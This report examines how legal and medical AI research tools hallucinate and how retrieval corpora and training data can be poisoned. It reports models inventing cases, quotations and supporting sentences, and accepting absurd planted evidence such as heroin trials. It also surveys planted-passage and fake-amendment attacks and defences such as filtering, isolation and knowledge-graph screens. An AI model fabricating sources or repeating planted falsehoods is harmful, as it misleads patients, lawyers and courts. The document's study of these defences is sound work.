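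The researchers chose 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, even if the source was a real case. It counted as incomplete if the tool didn't answer the question or answered correctly without citations.

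The last three columns show how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. Some answers had more than one cause.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search | Source doesn't apply | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

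Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mostly because it gave so few complete answers. About 45% of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. The complete answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than those from GPT-4 without retrieval.

Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents but misinterpreted them. It once cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI more often retrieved the wrong documents. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked about opinions by a fictional judge, it offered a real case by a different judge.

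None of these errors required poisoned data. Retrieval made it more likely that a cited case existed, but whether the case supported the answer was much less certain.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the 17% to 33% range isn't an estimate for everyday legal work. It also describes old products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the tests came before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower rate, but it did not publish them.

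### Newer measurements

A later Stanford test covered newer features of the same two platforms. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 US states. Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys answered 58% correctly, and the Protégé survey tool in Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%.

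Westlaw's tool reported 596 laws that the reference list didn't contain, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws on the list. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out much of the context they gave the other systems.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. It keeps each legal provision together with the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it. Some of its apparent errors were real laws that government lawyers had left off the reference list, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. The team didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the fairest comparison uses the original 83%. The gap between STARA and the commercial tools is still large, even though they searched the same state laws, which suggests that preparing the documents well matters a great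 deal.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* study is more favourable. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%. All four beat a group of lawyers working without generative AI. However, vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all missing.

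Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems, pairing each of two search methods with each of four language models. They used 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

A newer model didn't always help. On data protection questions, GPT-5 had such errors in fewer of its answers than GPT-4 with a keyword search (20% against 31%), but in more of them with a dense search (36% against 20%). The exact figures are uncertain because a stricter count of contradicted claims alone should never be higher than the broader count, yet for the best system on the civil code it was 16.6% against 8.3%.

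These studies define errors differently, so they can't show whether legal tools have improved since 2024. Errors still reach courts. In April 2026 a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* for a brief prepared with CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

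### When the model has learned a falsehood

In principle, a correct retrieved page can override a falsehood the model has learned, without retraining. The NYU team tried this with a model it had deliberately trained on vaccine misinformation and found no significant improvement, but that model had no instruction tuning and so hadn't learned to answer from a document.

According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the software added the abstract that best matched each opening and found only nine different abstracts in all. This points to another weakness, because the abstract closest to "vaccine risks" may not address the particular false claim the model has learned, just as a page about paracetamol may not mention the maximum dose.

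A current assistant would probably do better, because instruction-tuned models tend to follow the documents they receive. But it might repeat the correct dose without using it consistently in a calculation. Tian and Rizoiu's retrained models had a similar problem with capitals. A good test would give a poisoned, instruction-tuned model a document that directly contradicts the planted claim, and check both its answers and its decisions.

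### When the document is false

A model that has learned the right dose could in theory reject a page with the wrong one. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how readily models reject false medical evidence. They started with 203 questions comparing a treatment with an alternative, together with the clinical trials needed to answer each one. Then they replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials with one of four things:

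- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a different real medicine, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

The trial results stayed the same, so a trial of a blood pressure drug could become an equally successful trial of heroin. The researchers gave the 809 altered cases to nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could answer that the treatment's result was higher, lower or no different, or that the answer was uncertain.

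When models were not given the trials, they answered "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments, so they detected the alterations to some extent. When given the trials, they mostly accepted the evidence. Even after the researchers added a prompt encouraging scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, 13 or more percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. No model refused to answer.

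Larger models did no better, and neither did one trained for medicine. Some models identified the problem in their written reasoning but then gave reasons to dismiss it. One model's reasoning was that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

The wording of the task may have encouraged this. A typical question began "Given these studies", which could reasonably be read as a request to report what the studies found. The researchers don't think models should reject all surprising evidence, since a useful medical tool has to accept new findings. But a patient who reads that heroin improved an outcome needs a warning, and the answers rarely included one.

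A model would presumably accept a false dose of 6 grams even more readily than a SIM card. The made-up words are also like bixonimania, in that the model had learned nothing that could contradict the documents.

However, the researchers changed every trial that the model received, so it had no accurate documents to compare with the false ones. The experiment is strong evidence that models don't reliably reject absurd documents, but it doesn't show how they respond when a search returns both true and false pages.

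### Being found and being believed

A planted document changes an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model then gives the false answer instead of the true one. Zhang and colleagues measured these two steps separately in their test of research agents and found that agents often retrieved an altered page without recommending the fake product.

A system can retrieve planted text much more often than it repeats it in answers. In a master's thesis on British building rules, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), the test system retrieved planted text for every targeted question, even with only one false passage per question. But with five false passages per question, it gave the planted value for only 33 of 150 questions (22%).

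The official rules were still in the collection, which may explain why the model followed the false text much less readily than in the medical experiment. More planted passages also made the attack more successful. If this carries over to medicine, one page with the wrong paracetamol dose would do limited damage among several correct ones, but a false page on a subject that few other pages cover would be much more dangerous.

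When the attack did work, readers had little chance of noticing from the wording of the answer. With the poisoned collection, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. The thesis covers one system and one language model, so the 22% success rate may not apply to others.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Many defences try to remove planted documents after the search. TrustRAG, for example, groups the retrieved documents by their embeddings and looks for groups whose documents are suspiciously similar, because an attacker may plant several near-copies. It then compares the remaining information with what the model learned in training.

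Filtering out documents suspected of being poisoned can remove far too many clean ones. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional events, which the model couldn't have learned about in training. Nobody had poisoned the documents, but TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved ones, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. The test is extreme, but grounding should be most useful when, as here, the model doesn't already know the answer.

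A document's similarity to others is also an unreliable sign of poisoning. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShieldRAG* that many planted documents were close in meaning to genuine documents on the same question. Filters that look for unusual documents can miss planted ones that resemble genuine ones.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences that work within the search itself, which takes less computation than running a large language model again. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages the embeddings of different combinations, so that one manipulated fragment has less influence on the ranking. RAGMask hides short stretches of a document and checks whether the document's match with the question drops sharply. If it does, someone may have added the hidden text to raise the document's ranking.

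In the reported tests, both methods consistently reduced successful attacks on two document collections while preserving ordinary search performance. But an attack counted as successful if the search retrieved a planted document, and the tests didn't measure the final answers. The defences also target text that pushes an irrelevant document up the rankings. A false page about paracetamol doses is already relevant to a question about them, so the defences may find nothing unusual in it.

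### Isolating and comparing documents

RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. If four pages give a dose of 4 grams and one falsely gives 6, the false page can't influence how the model reads the others. The method can guarantee a limit on the damage as long as few enough of the retrieved documents are false, but it offers no protection if most of them are.

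Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise this approach for needing too much computation, since a product that retrieves five documents must run the model at least five times. The approach also assumes that each document is enough on its own to answer the question. That works for a simple dose limit but less well for a patient with kidney disease who takes several medicines, because the answer may depend on combining two or three documents.

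Wei and colleagues propose a defence, ShieldRAG, that searches the collection again for more evidence. It drafts an answer from each retrieved document and runs a new search for each draft, excluding documents it has already used. For the paracetamol question, it would search separately for evidence on 4 grams and on 6 grams. The model then weighs the new evidence together with what it learned in training. Wei and colleagues report competitive results on three sets of questions, but they acknowledge that the second search can also return poisoned documents.

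Comparing documents with what the model has learned helps if the model has the right dose and the page is wrong. But if the model has learned 6 grams and the page correctly gives 4, the same comparison could lead the product to discount the correct page. The comparison doesn't show which of the two is wrong, so a defence against corpus poisoning can make it harder to correct training poisoning or fabrication.

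### What a low attack rate can hide

A defence can also stop attacks by making the system refuse to answer. In the building-rules experiment, He tested a retrieval filter, a check on the knowledge graph and a check on the finished answer, in every combination. Every combination that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the questions targeted by planted text. These combinations also lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when the collection contained no planted text.

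The retrieval filter did much better. It accepted text only from documents on an approved list, so it didn't have to judge whether a passage was true. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main set-up, although a variant lost 32 points.

But text from an unapproved document could still get past the filter through the system's knowledge graph. The graph contained short descriptions that the system had generated from the documents without recording their sources. In a separate test, an official amendment missing from the approved list reached the model the same way on 14 of 16 questions, which is partly why the filter seemed to do no harm there.

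Anyone comparing defences therefore needs to know how many attacks each one stops, how often it refuses to answer, and how accurate it is on clean documents.

### When the search finds nothing useful

A strict filter also makes it more likely that the model will have no relevant document to read. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT reported eight times that it couldn't find the right documents, though it would still answer from what it had learned. Some of these answers earned partial credit. Answering without a source seems reasonable when a lawyer will check the answer, but it is riskier when a patient is asking about a dose. A model that had learned the false limit could report that it had found no source and still recommend 6 grams.

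Models don't always include such a warning. When Mo and colleagues gave models the altered medical questions without trials, the models expressed uncertainty less often in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some wrote plausible explanations of the effects of toxic substances instead of questioning whether they were treatments. People usually ask chatbots for free-form answers, so multiple-choice tests may make this fallback look safer than it is.

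The product could instead decline to answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most questions in the 2024 tests, largely because it searched only practical guidance written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. A tool that answers so few questions won't replace ordinary research, but a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

The model may also guess information missing from a retrieved page and cite that page anyway. A link to a hospital website would make a guessed dose harder to distrust.

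### Closed collections and the open web

In a closed collection, such as a legal database or a hospital's drug guide, the owner chooses the documents. This makes planting false text much harder than on the open web, where posting a comment may be enough. But the owner can still admit false text by accident, as Westlaw and Lexis did with the invented *Varghese* case.

Genuine documents can also go out of date. Lexis+ AI once described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A superseded dosing guideline could cause the same error in a medical tool. Filters for planted text wouldn't catch it, because the guideline came from a trusted source. The collection would need to record which guideline replaced it, and the product would need to use that information.

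Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect that the software wrote the answer first and then withheld citations to cases that Westlaw had marked as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be wrong were the hardest to check because they had no citations.

The evidence that closed collections make answers more accurate is weak. The specialist tools in the Vals AI test were no more accurate on average than ChatGPT, which searched the open web. They scored six points higher for the quality of their sources, but ChatGPT scored higher on sources when questions required the latest information. The main advantage of a closed collection is control over who can add documents, which an ordinary accuracy test like this one, with no planted documents, doesn't measure.

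A product could also combine the two approaches by answering dose questions only from a maintained drug guide and searching the web for shopping advice.

A closed collection also needs updates, and someone could disguise false text as an update. When He added fabricated amendment notices to the building rules, the system repeated them in all 18 test answers. The thesis recommends that organisations verify and log every document, including official amendments, before adding it to the search index. They would also need to do this quickly, because doctors can't get a correct new dose from the system until it is approved.

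## What citation and fact checking can catch

A company can also check an answer after the model has written it, whatever the model learned or retrieved. If the answer cites a source, a checker can apply four tests in order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the words quoted from it?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is the source itself right?

Citation checking only establishes whether the cited source supports the claim. Finding out whether the source is right is fact checking, and it requires evidence from elsewhere.

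### Four kinds of false citation

The new warnings on Lexis are due to label each suspect citation as one of four kinds, which a company representative described to UNC Law Library. The examples below come from real court filings described in *Who Checks the Citations?*, except for the false quotation, which comes from Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*

| Kind of false citation | Example | Test that catches it |
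|---|---|---|
| Fictional citation | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which doesn't exist | Existence |
| Fictional case name with a real but unrelated citation | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Existence, if the checker compares the name with the number |
| Fictional quotation from a real case | A sentence about lawyers' duties that isn't in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* | Quotation |
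| Fictional holding from a real case | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about defamation that it doesn't contain | Support |

A checker that looked up only the number for *Tinch* would find a real case and pass the citation. None of Lexis's four labels covers a real source that is wrong, because the labels are meant for material an AI tool made up.

### An invented case and an invented disease

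The airline case *Varghese* fails the existence test because ChatGPT made it up. But anyone who checked the brief against the fake excerpt the lawyers filed could have found the quoted words and agreed that they supported the argument. Checkers therefore have to run the tests in order, on a copy of the source they found independently. Even then, a text search could have misled a checker during the few days when Westlaw and Lexis carried the fake text.

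The hoax papers on bixonimania are much harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot says that blue light from screens can cause bixonimania and cites one of the two preprints. The paper existed, so the citation passes the first test. A quotation copied from it would pass too, and the paper's description of the disease supports the claim. A checker that read the whole paper should detect the statement that all of it was made up, but many tools check only the passage that best matches the claim. A hoaxer trying to avoid detection would also leave that statement out.

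Only the last test, whether the source is true, reliably exposes the preprint, because the disease it describes does not exist. Most corpus poisoning also requires that test. The PDFs with fake Emirates phone numbers, for example, existed and contained the numbers that chatbots quoted from them. Citation checking therefore mainly catches sources and quotations that the AI made up.

### How well software finds nonexistent sources

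Looking up a case should be the easiest check to automate, although free databases are incomplete. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave five models tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. The models had to find errors that the researchers inserted into excerpts from real briefs. All but the smallest model caught more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names.

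However, 132 genuine citations in the test were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 more often searched other sources before classifying a citation.

GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all errors, but only 40.8% of its alarms were correct. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running the Opus 4.8 model, caught 62.8%, but 76.1% of its alarms were correct. Some of the alarms counted as false were useful, because the software found more than ten citation typos that lawyers had made before chatbots existed.

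The researchers allowed 30 steps for each excerpt, and GPT-5 reached that limit on 29.5% of them. The typical excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need access to the cases. Commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 for a search, but in Canada the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search there.

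Scientific references cause even more false alarms. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open tools on two sets of references. One set combined genuine references from official records with fakes the researchers made by altering such records. The other set came from real manuscripts. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of the fakes in both sets, but 74% of its alarms were correct in the first set and only 20% in the second.

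Only 14% of references in the real manuscripts were fake, compared with 41% in the artificial set. That alone would have reduced GPTZero's share of correct alarms to about 40%. The share fell further because GPTZero wrongly flagged 47% of genuine references in the manuscripts, up from 17% in the artificial set. GPT-5.2 flagged no genuine references in the artificial set but 48% in the manuscripts, presumably because researchers' own reference lists are untidy. Shi and colleagues' own tool did best, with 75% of its alarms correct in the manuscripts, but that result needs an independent test.

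*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) gives another example of false alarms. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. He withdrew the finding in November because his software had misread references in PDFs. Lost spaces had joined identifiers to the text after them, and fragments of tables had looked like citations. None of the 939 citations the software had flagged was fabricated.

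When İlter checked the papers' source files instead, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of them combined parts of real publications, such as a real system's name with invented authors. Two of these nine had the correct identifier for the work they distorted, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm them. An automatic comparison of authors' names caught only two of the nine.

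A checker should say whether it searched and found nothing or couldn't complete the search. Even a completed search can mislead. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used a second model with web search to re-examine 75 references that the study's software had classed as hallucinated, and eight turned out to be real.

### Checking quotations and support

Once a checker has the source, an ordinary text search can usually show whether it contains a quotation. Language models are less dependable at this. Verma gave 14 model set-ups a paragraph from a court opinion or a lawyer's brief and the text of the cited page, and asked whether the page supported the claim. In some examples, he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. In others, he changed only the page number, so the model received a different page of the right case.

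The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows results for four of the set-ups on court opinions. Each arrow runs from the result with ordinary instructions to the result with stricter instructions to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations wrongly flagged |
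|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |

The stricter instructions caught more errors but also produced more false alarms. In one example, a court had quoted a statement that judges must read a company's claims in context. The substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 accepted it, citing an explicit sentence about context that the page didn't contain. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined had an invented justification like this, which could easily reassure a busy lawyer.

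In the test in *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the paper's software retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the gap. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page number and the claim included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A plain text search would have caught most of these errors, though it needs the text of the opinion. GPT-5 also caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, although the paper's conclusion calls those the hardest errors to detect.

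A wrong page number is often a minor mistake, since the right passage may be a few pages away. Verma's result matters more because it suggests that models confuse a text on the right topic with one that supports the claim. In a test closer to real misrepresentation, Verma replaced the cited case with another cited earlier in the same opinion, and the models caught 74% to 93% of the swaps. This is much better, but a lawyer using a tool that misses one misrepresented case in ten still has a lot to check.

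### What courts require

Courts have mostly responded by making the person who signs a filing responsible for its citations. On 28 May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), amended its signature rule, effective 15 June. Anyone who signs a court document in the state, including people without a lawyer, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a judge can reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case or order the signer to pay costs.

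The amendment replaced varying local orders. For example, the Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* required filers to disclose any use of generative AI on the document and certify that they had verified its accuracy. Local courts in Florida may no longer require this. The statewide approach seems better because a fake case is equally harmful whether or not the filer admits to using AI.

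The word "exist" clearly covers the existence test. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name, number and page are right, or also that the case supports the argument. In *a positive step*, dwlangham (2026) takes the broader view that a signer also vouches for what the filing says the cases mean.

New York's rule, Part 161, requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its limitations and make sure that their filings are accurate and cite no fictitious authority (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). Reuters reported that a US magistrate judge had asked the federal courts' rule-making body to consider a policy like Florida's.

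There seems to be no published evidence that these rules reduce errors. Lawyers already had a professional duty to check their citations, and judges have complained that lighter penalties didn't deter people. The decline in Charlotin's count of new cases isn't good evidence that the rules work, since it began before the Florida rule took effect and the count covers many jurisdictions. A fairer test would compare Florida filings before and after June with filings in states that didn't change their rules.

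Giving opposing lawyers an incentive to report fabricated citations may also help. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a lawyer cited fabricated authorities, but a California appeals court refused to make the lawyer pay the opposing side, partly because the opponents hadn't alerted the court to the fakes. Opposing lawyers have the skills and motive to look up a case, while someone without a lawyer may have no access to a legal database.

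### How the NYU screen works

A medical answer often has no citation to check. The NYU team therefore compares the answer's claims with a knowledge graph. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes the steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a passage and extracts its medical claims as linked pairs. "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke", for example, links a drug and a condition by the relationship "may treat".
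2. A smaller model matches each term to the closest one in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
3. The program looks for the same linked pair in the graph, which has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships.
4. If the pair is missing, the program flags the claim as false. If the claim contains a negation, the program reverses the result.

The last step is necessary because the graph records mostly positive facts. For example, it doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for hemorrhagic stroke, a bleed in the brain. The program therefore rejects the claim that aspirin treats this kind of stroke and accepts the claim that it doesn't.

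The 91.9% of harmful passages that the screen caught is called its *recall*. *Precision* is the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, and the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A high F1 score requires both to be high. The abstract of *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives the recall and an F1 score of 85.7%, from which one can work out the precision:

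precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)
= 0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (1.838 − 0.857)
≈ 0.80

About four in five alarms were therefore correct, and the supplement confirms this with a figure of 80.3%.

### False alarms when harmful answers are rare

That precision depends on how many of the test passages were harmful. The supplement doesn't give that number, but it reports that the screen classified 78.1% of passages correctly, which is enough to calculate it.

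The test results imply that the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. For every 100 harmful passages, it missed about 8 and wrongly flagged about 22.5 harmless ones, a total of 30.6 errors. Errors made up 21.9% of the test, so there were about 140 passages for every 100 harmful ones. Roughly 71% of the passages were therefore harmful, and the screen flagged 22.5 of every 40 harmless ones. Figures in the supplement for a version with a different knowledge graph imply almost the same share of harmful passages.

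The NYU screen's F1 score of 85.7% on this test is much less impressive than it sounds, because a screen that flagged every passage would have scored about 83%.

Most answers from a medical assistant are presumably harmless. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 answers if the screen still caught 91.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 56% of the rest:

| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
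|---|---|---|---|
| 71%, as in the test | 6,525 | 1,624 | 80% |
| 10% | 919 | 5,040 | 15% |
| 1% | 92 | 5,544 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 5,594 | 0.2% |

The false-alarm rate in practice could be quite different, because the test passages came from small experimental models. A current assistant might stick more closely to standard facts that are in the graph, but it might also give more detail, and each extra claim could trigger a false alarm. Even a far better screen could still raise mostly false alarms when harmful answers are rare. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, and 1% of all answers were harmful, about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

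### What the screen misses or wrongly flags

A claim can be true even if its pair is missing from the graph. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025), which describes a similar tool from the drug company Novo Nordisk, points out that such a claim may be a new finding, an unsupported statement or a fact that the graph lacks. The NYU screen treats all three as false. If a regulator approved a drug for a new use last month, the screen would flag a correct answer about that use until someone updated the graph.

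Gaps in the graph can also make the screen accept false claims that something isn't so. For example, if the graph has no link between a vaccine and the disease it prevents, the screen will reject the true claim that the vaccine works and accept the false claim that it doesn't.

The choice of graph therefore matters a lot. The NYU team also tried the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies maintained by the US National Institutes of Health. It recognised only about 11% of true relationships and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

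The screen isn't designed to check doses. The graph can record that paracetamol treats pain, but the relationships listed in the supplement, such as "may treat" and "may cause", don't include amounts. An answer that recommends 6 grams a day instead of 4 could pass because the drug and the condition are correctly linked. If GPT-4 extracted the dose as a separate claim, the screen would probably flag both the right dose and the wrong one.

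Exceptions cause a similar problem. A drug may treat a condition in most adults but be dangerous in pregnancy or for someone with liver disease. The graph can store a warning about the drug, but the screen checks only the claims an answer makes, so it wouldn't catch an answer that left the warning out.

The graph can also contain errors. Software compiled it from PubMed abstracts and papers in PubMed Central, which later included the *Cureus* article that cited the bixonimania hoax. The NYU team's graph predates the hoax, but a graph built the same way in 2025 could have included the fake disease, and a fact check against that graph could then have accepted it as real. Someone could also corrupt a graph deliberately. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether an attacker could use AI-written text to do this to graphs built from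 medical papers.

Even without such an entry, the screen might miss bixonimania, because it looks for the closest match to an unfamiliar term and could treat the disease as a real eyelid condition. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more cautious checker, FAITH, which labels a claim "unverifiable" if it can't match the terms and leaves that claim out of the answer's score. This avoids false alarms about new treatments, but an answer about an invented disease could then go unflagged unless the product shows the label to the user.

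FAITH also follows chains of relationships instead of requiring a direct link. Zhou and colleagues report that its scores agreed with clinicians' judgements considerably better than those of other automatic methods. They used a newer version of the vocabulary collection that had worked badly for the NYU team, so how a graph is searched seems to matter as well as what it contains.

TripleCheck compares each claim with a graph and the documents that the product retrieved. For about 10% of the unsupported or contradicted claims in a standard test, it found support in the graph but not in the documents. One was the true claim that a lack of vitamin B12 raises levels of homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood. In such cases the answer needs a better source rather than a correction. But agreement between the graph and the documents is weaker evidence if both drew on the same false paper.

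### Human review

A person can judge many things that these programs can't, such as whether a dose suits a patient or whether a case really supports an argument, but the amount of reading makes this difficult. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls it impractical and prohibitively expensive for experts to screen a model's training data. Reviewing answers is a smaller job, but it has to continue for as long as the model is in use.

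There seem to be no published measurements of how much time clinicians spend reviewing a medical assistant's answers. As a rough illustration, suppose that each review takes two minutes and 1% of 10,000 answers are harmful. Reading every answer would take 333 hours. Reading only those flagged by the NYU screen would take 188 hours and find at most 92 of the 100 harmful ones, or about two hours for each one found. With the better screen, which wrongly flags only 5% of harmless answers, the reading would take about 20 hours, or 13 minutes for each harmful answer found. Reducing false alarms may therefore help a hospital more than catching the last few errors.

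A doctor can review a draft letter before it goes out, but a patient using a chatbot expects an answer within seconds. NYU Langone Health says its screen works in near-real time. If no clinician is available to review a flagged answer, the product has to withhold it or show it with a warning. At the false-alarm rate implied by the NYU test, the product would withhold or put warnings on more than half of its harmless answers, and users would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

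Lawyers face a similar choice. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, and five point to pages that don't support the claim. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would flag about 15 citations, three of them correctly. A lawyer who checked only those 15 would avoid most of the work but miss two bad citations. With the stricter instructions, the model would flag about 22 and probably catch one more bad citation. Either result may be acceptable for a first draft, but neither would satisfy a rule that makes the signer answerable for every citation.

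Human judgement isn't perfect either. When Verma asked three legal analysts to judge the same citations, all three agreed on nine of ten from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that whether a citation supports a claim is sometimes a matter of opinion.

İlter's audit of survey papers shows how much checking it can take to find rare fakes. Software cleared most of the references but left 326 for review, about 25 for each of the 13 fabrications. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts for him to review, and only 46 of the references were searched for individually.

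A sensible approach would be for software to look up every source and search for every quotation, then show the reviewer the relevant passage next to the claim. A reviewer who sees the page about Atlantic City casinos can reject it in seconds, but may well accept the claim if shown only the model's statement that the page supports it.
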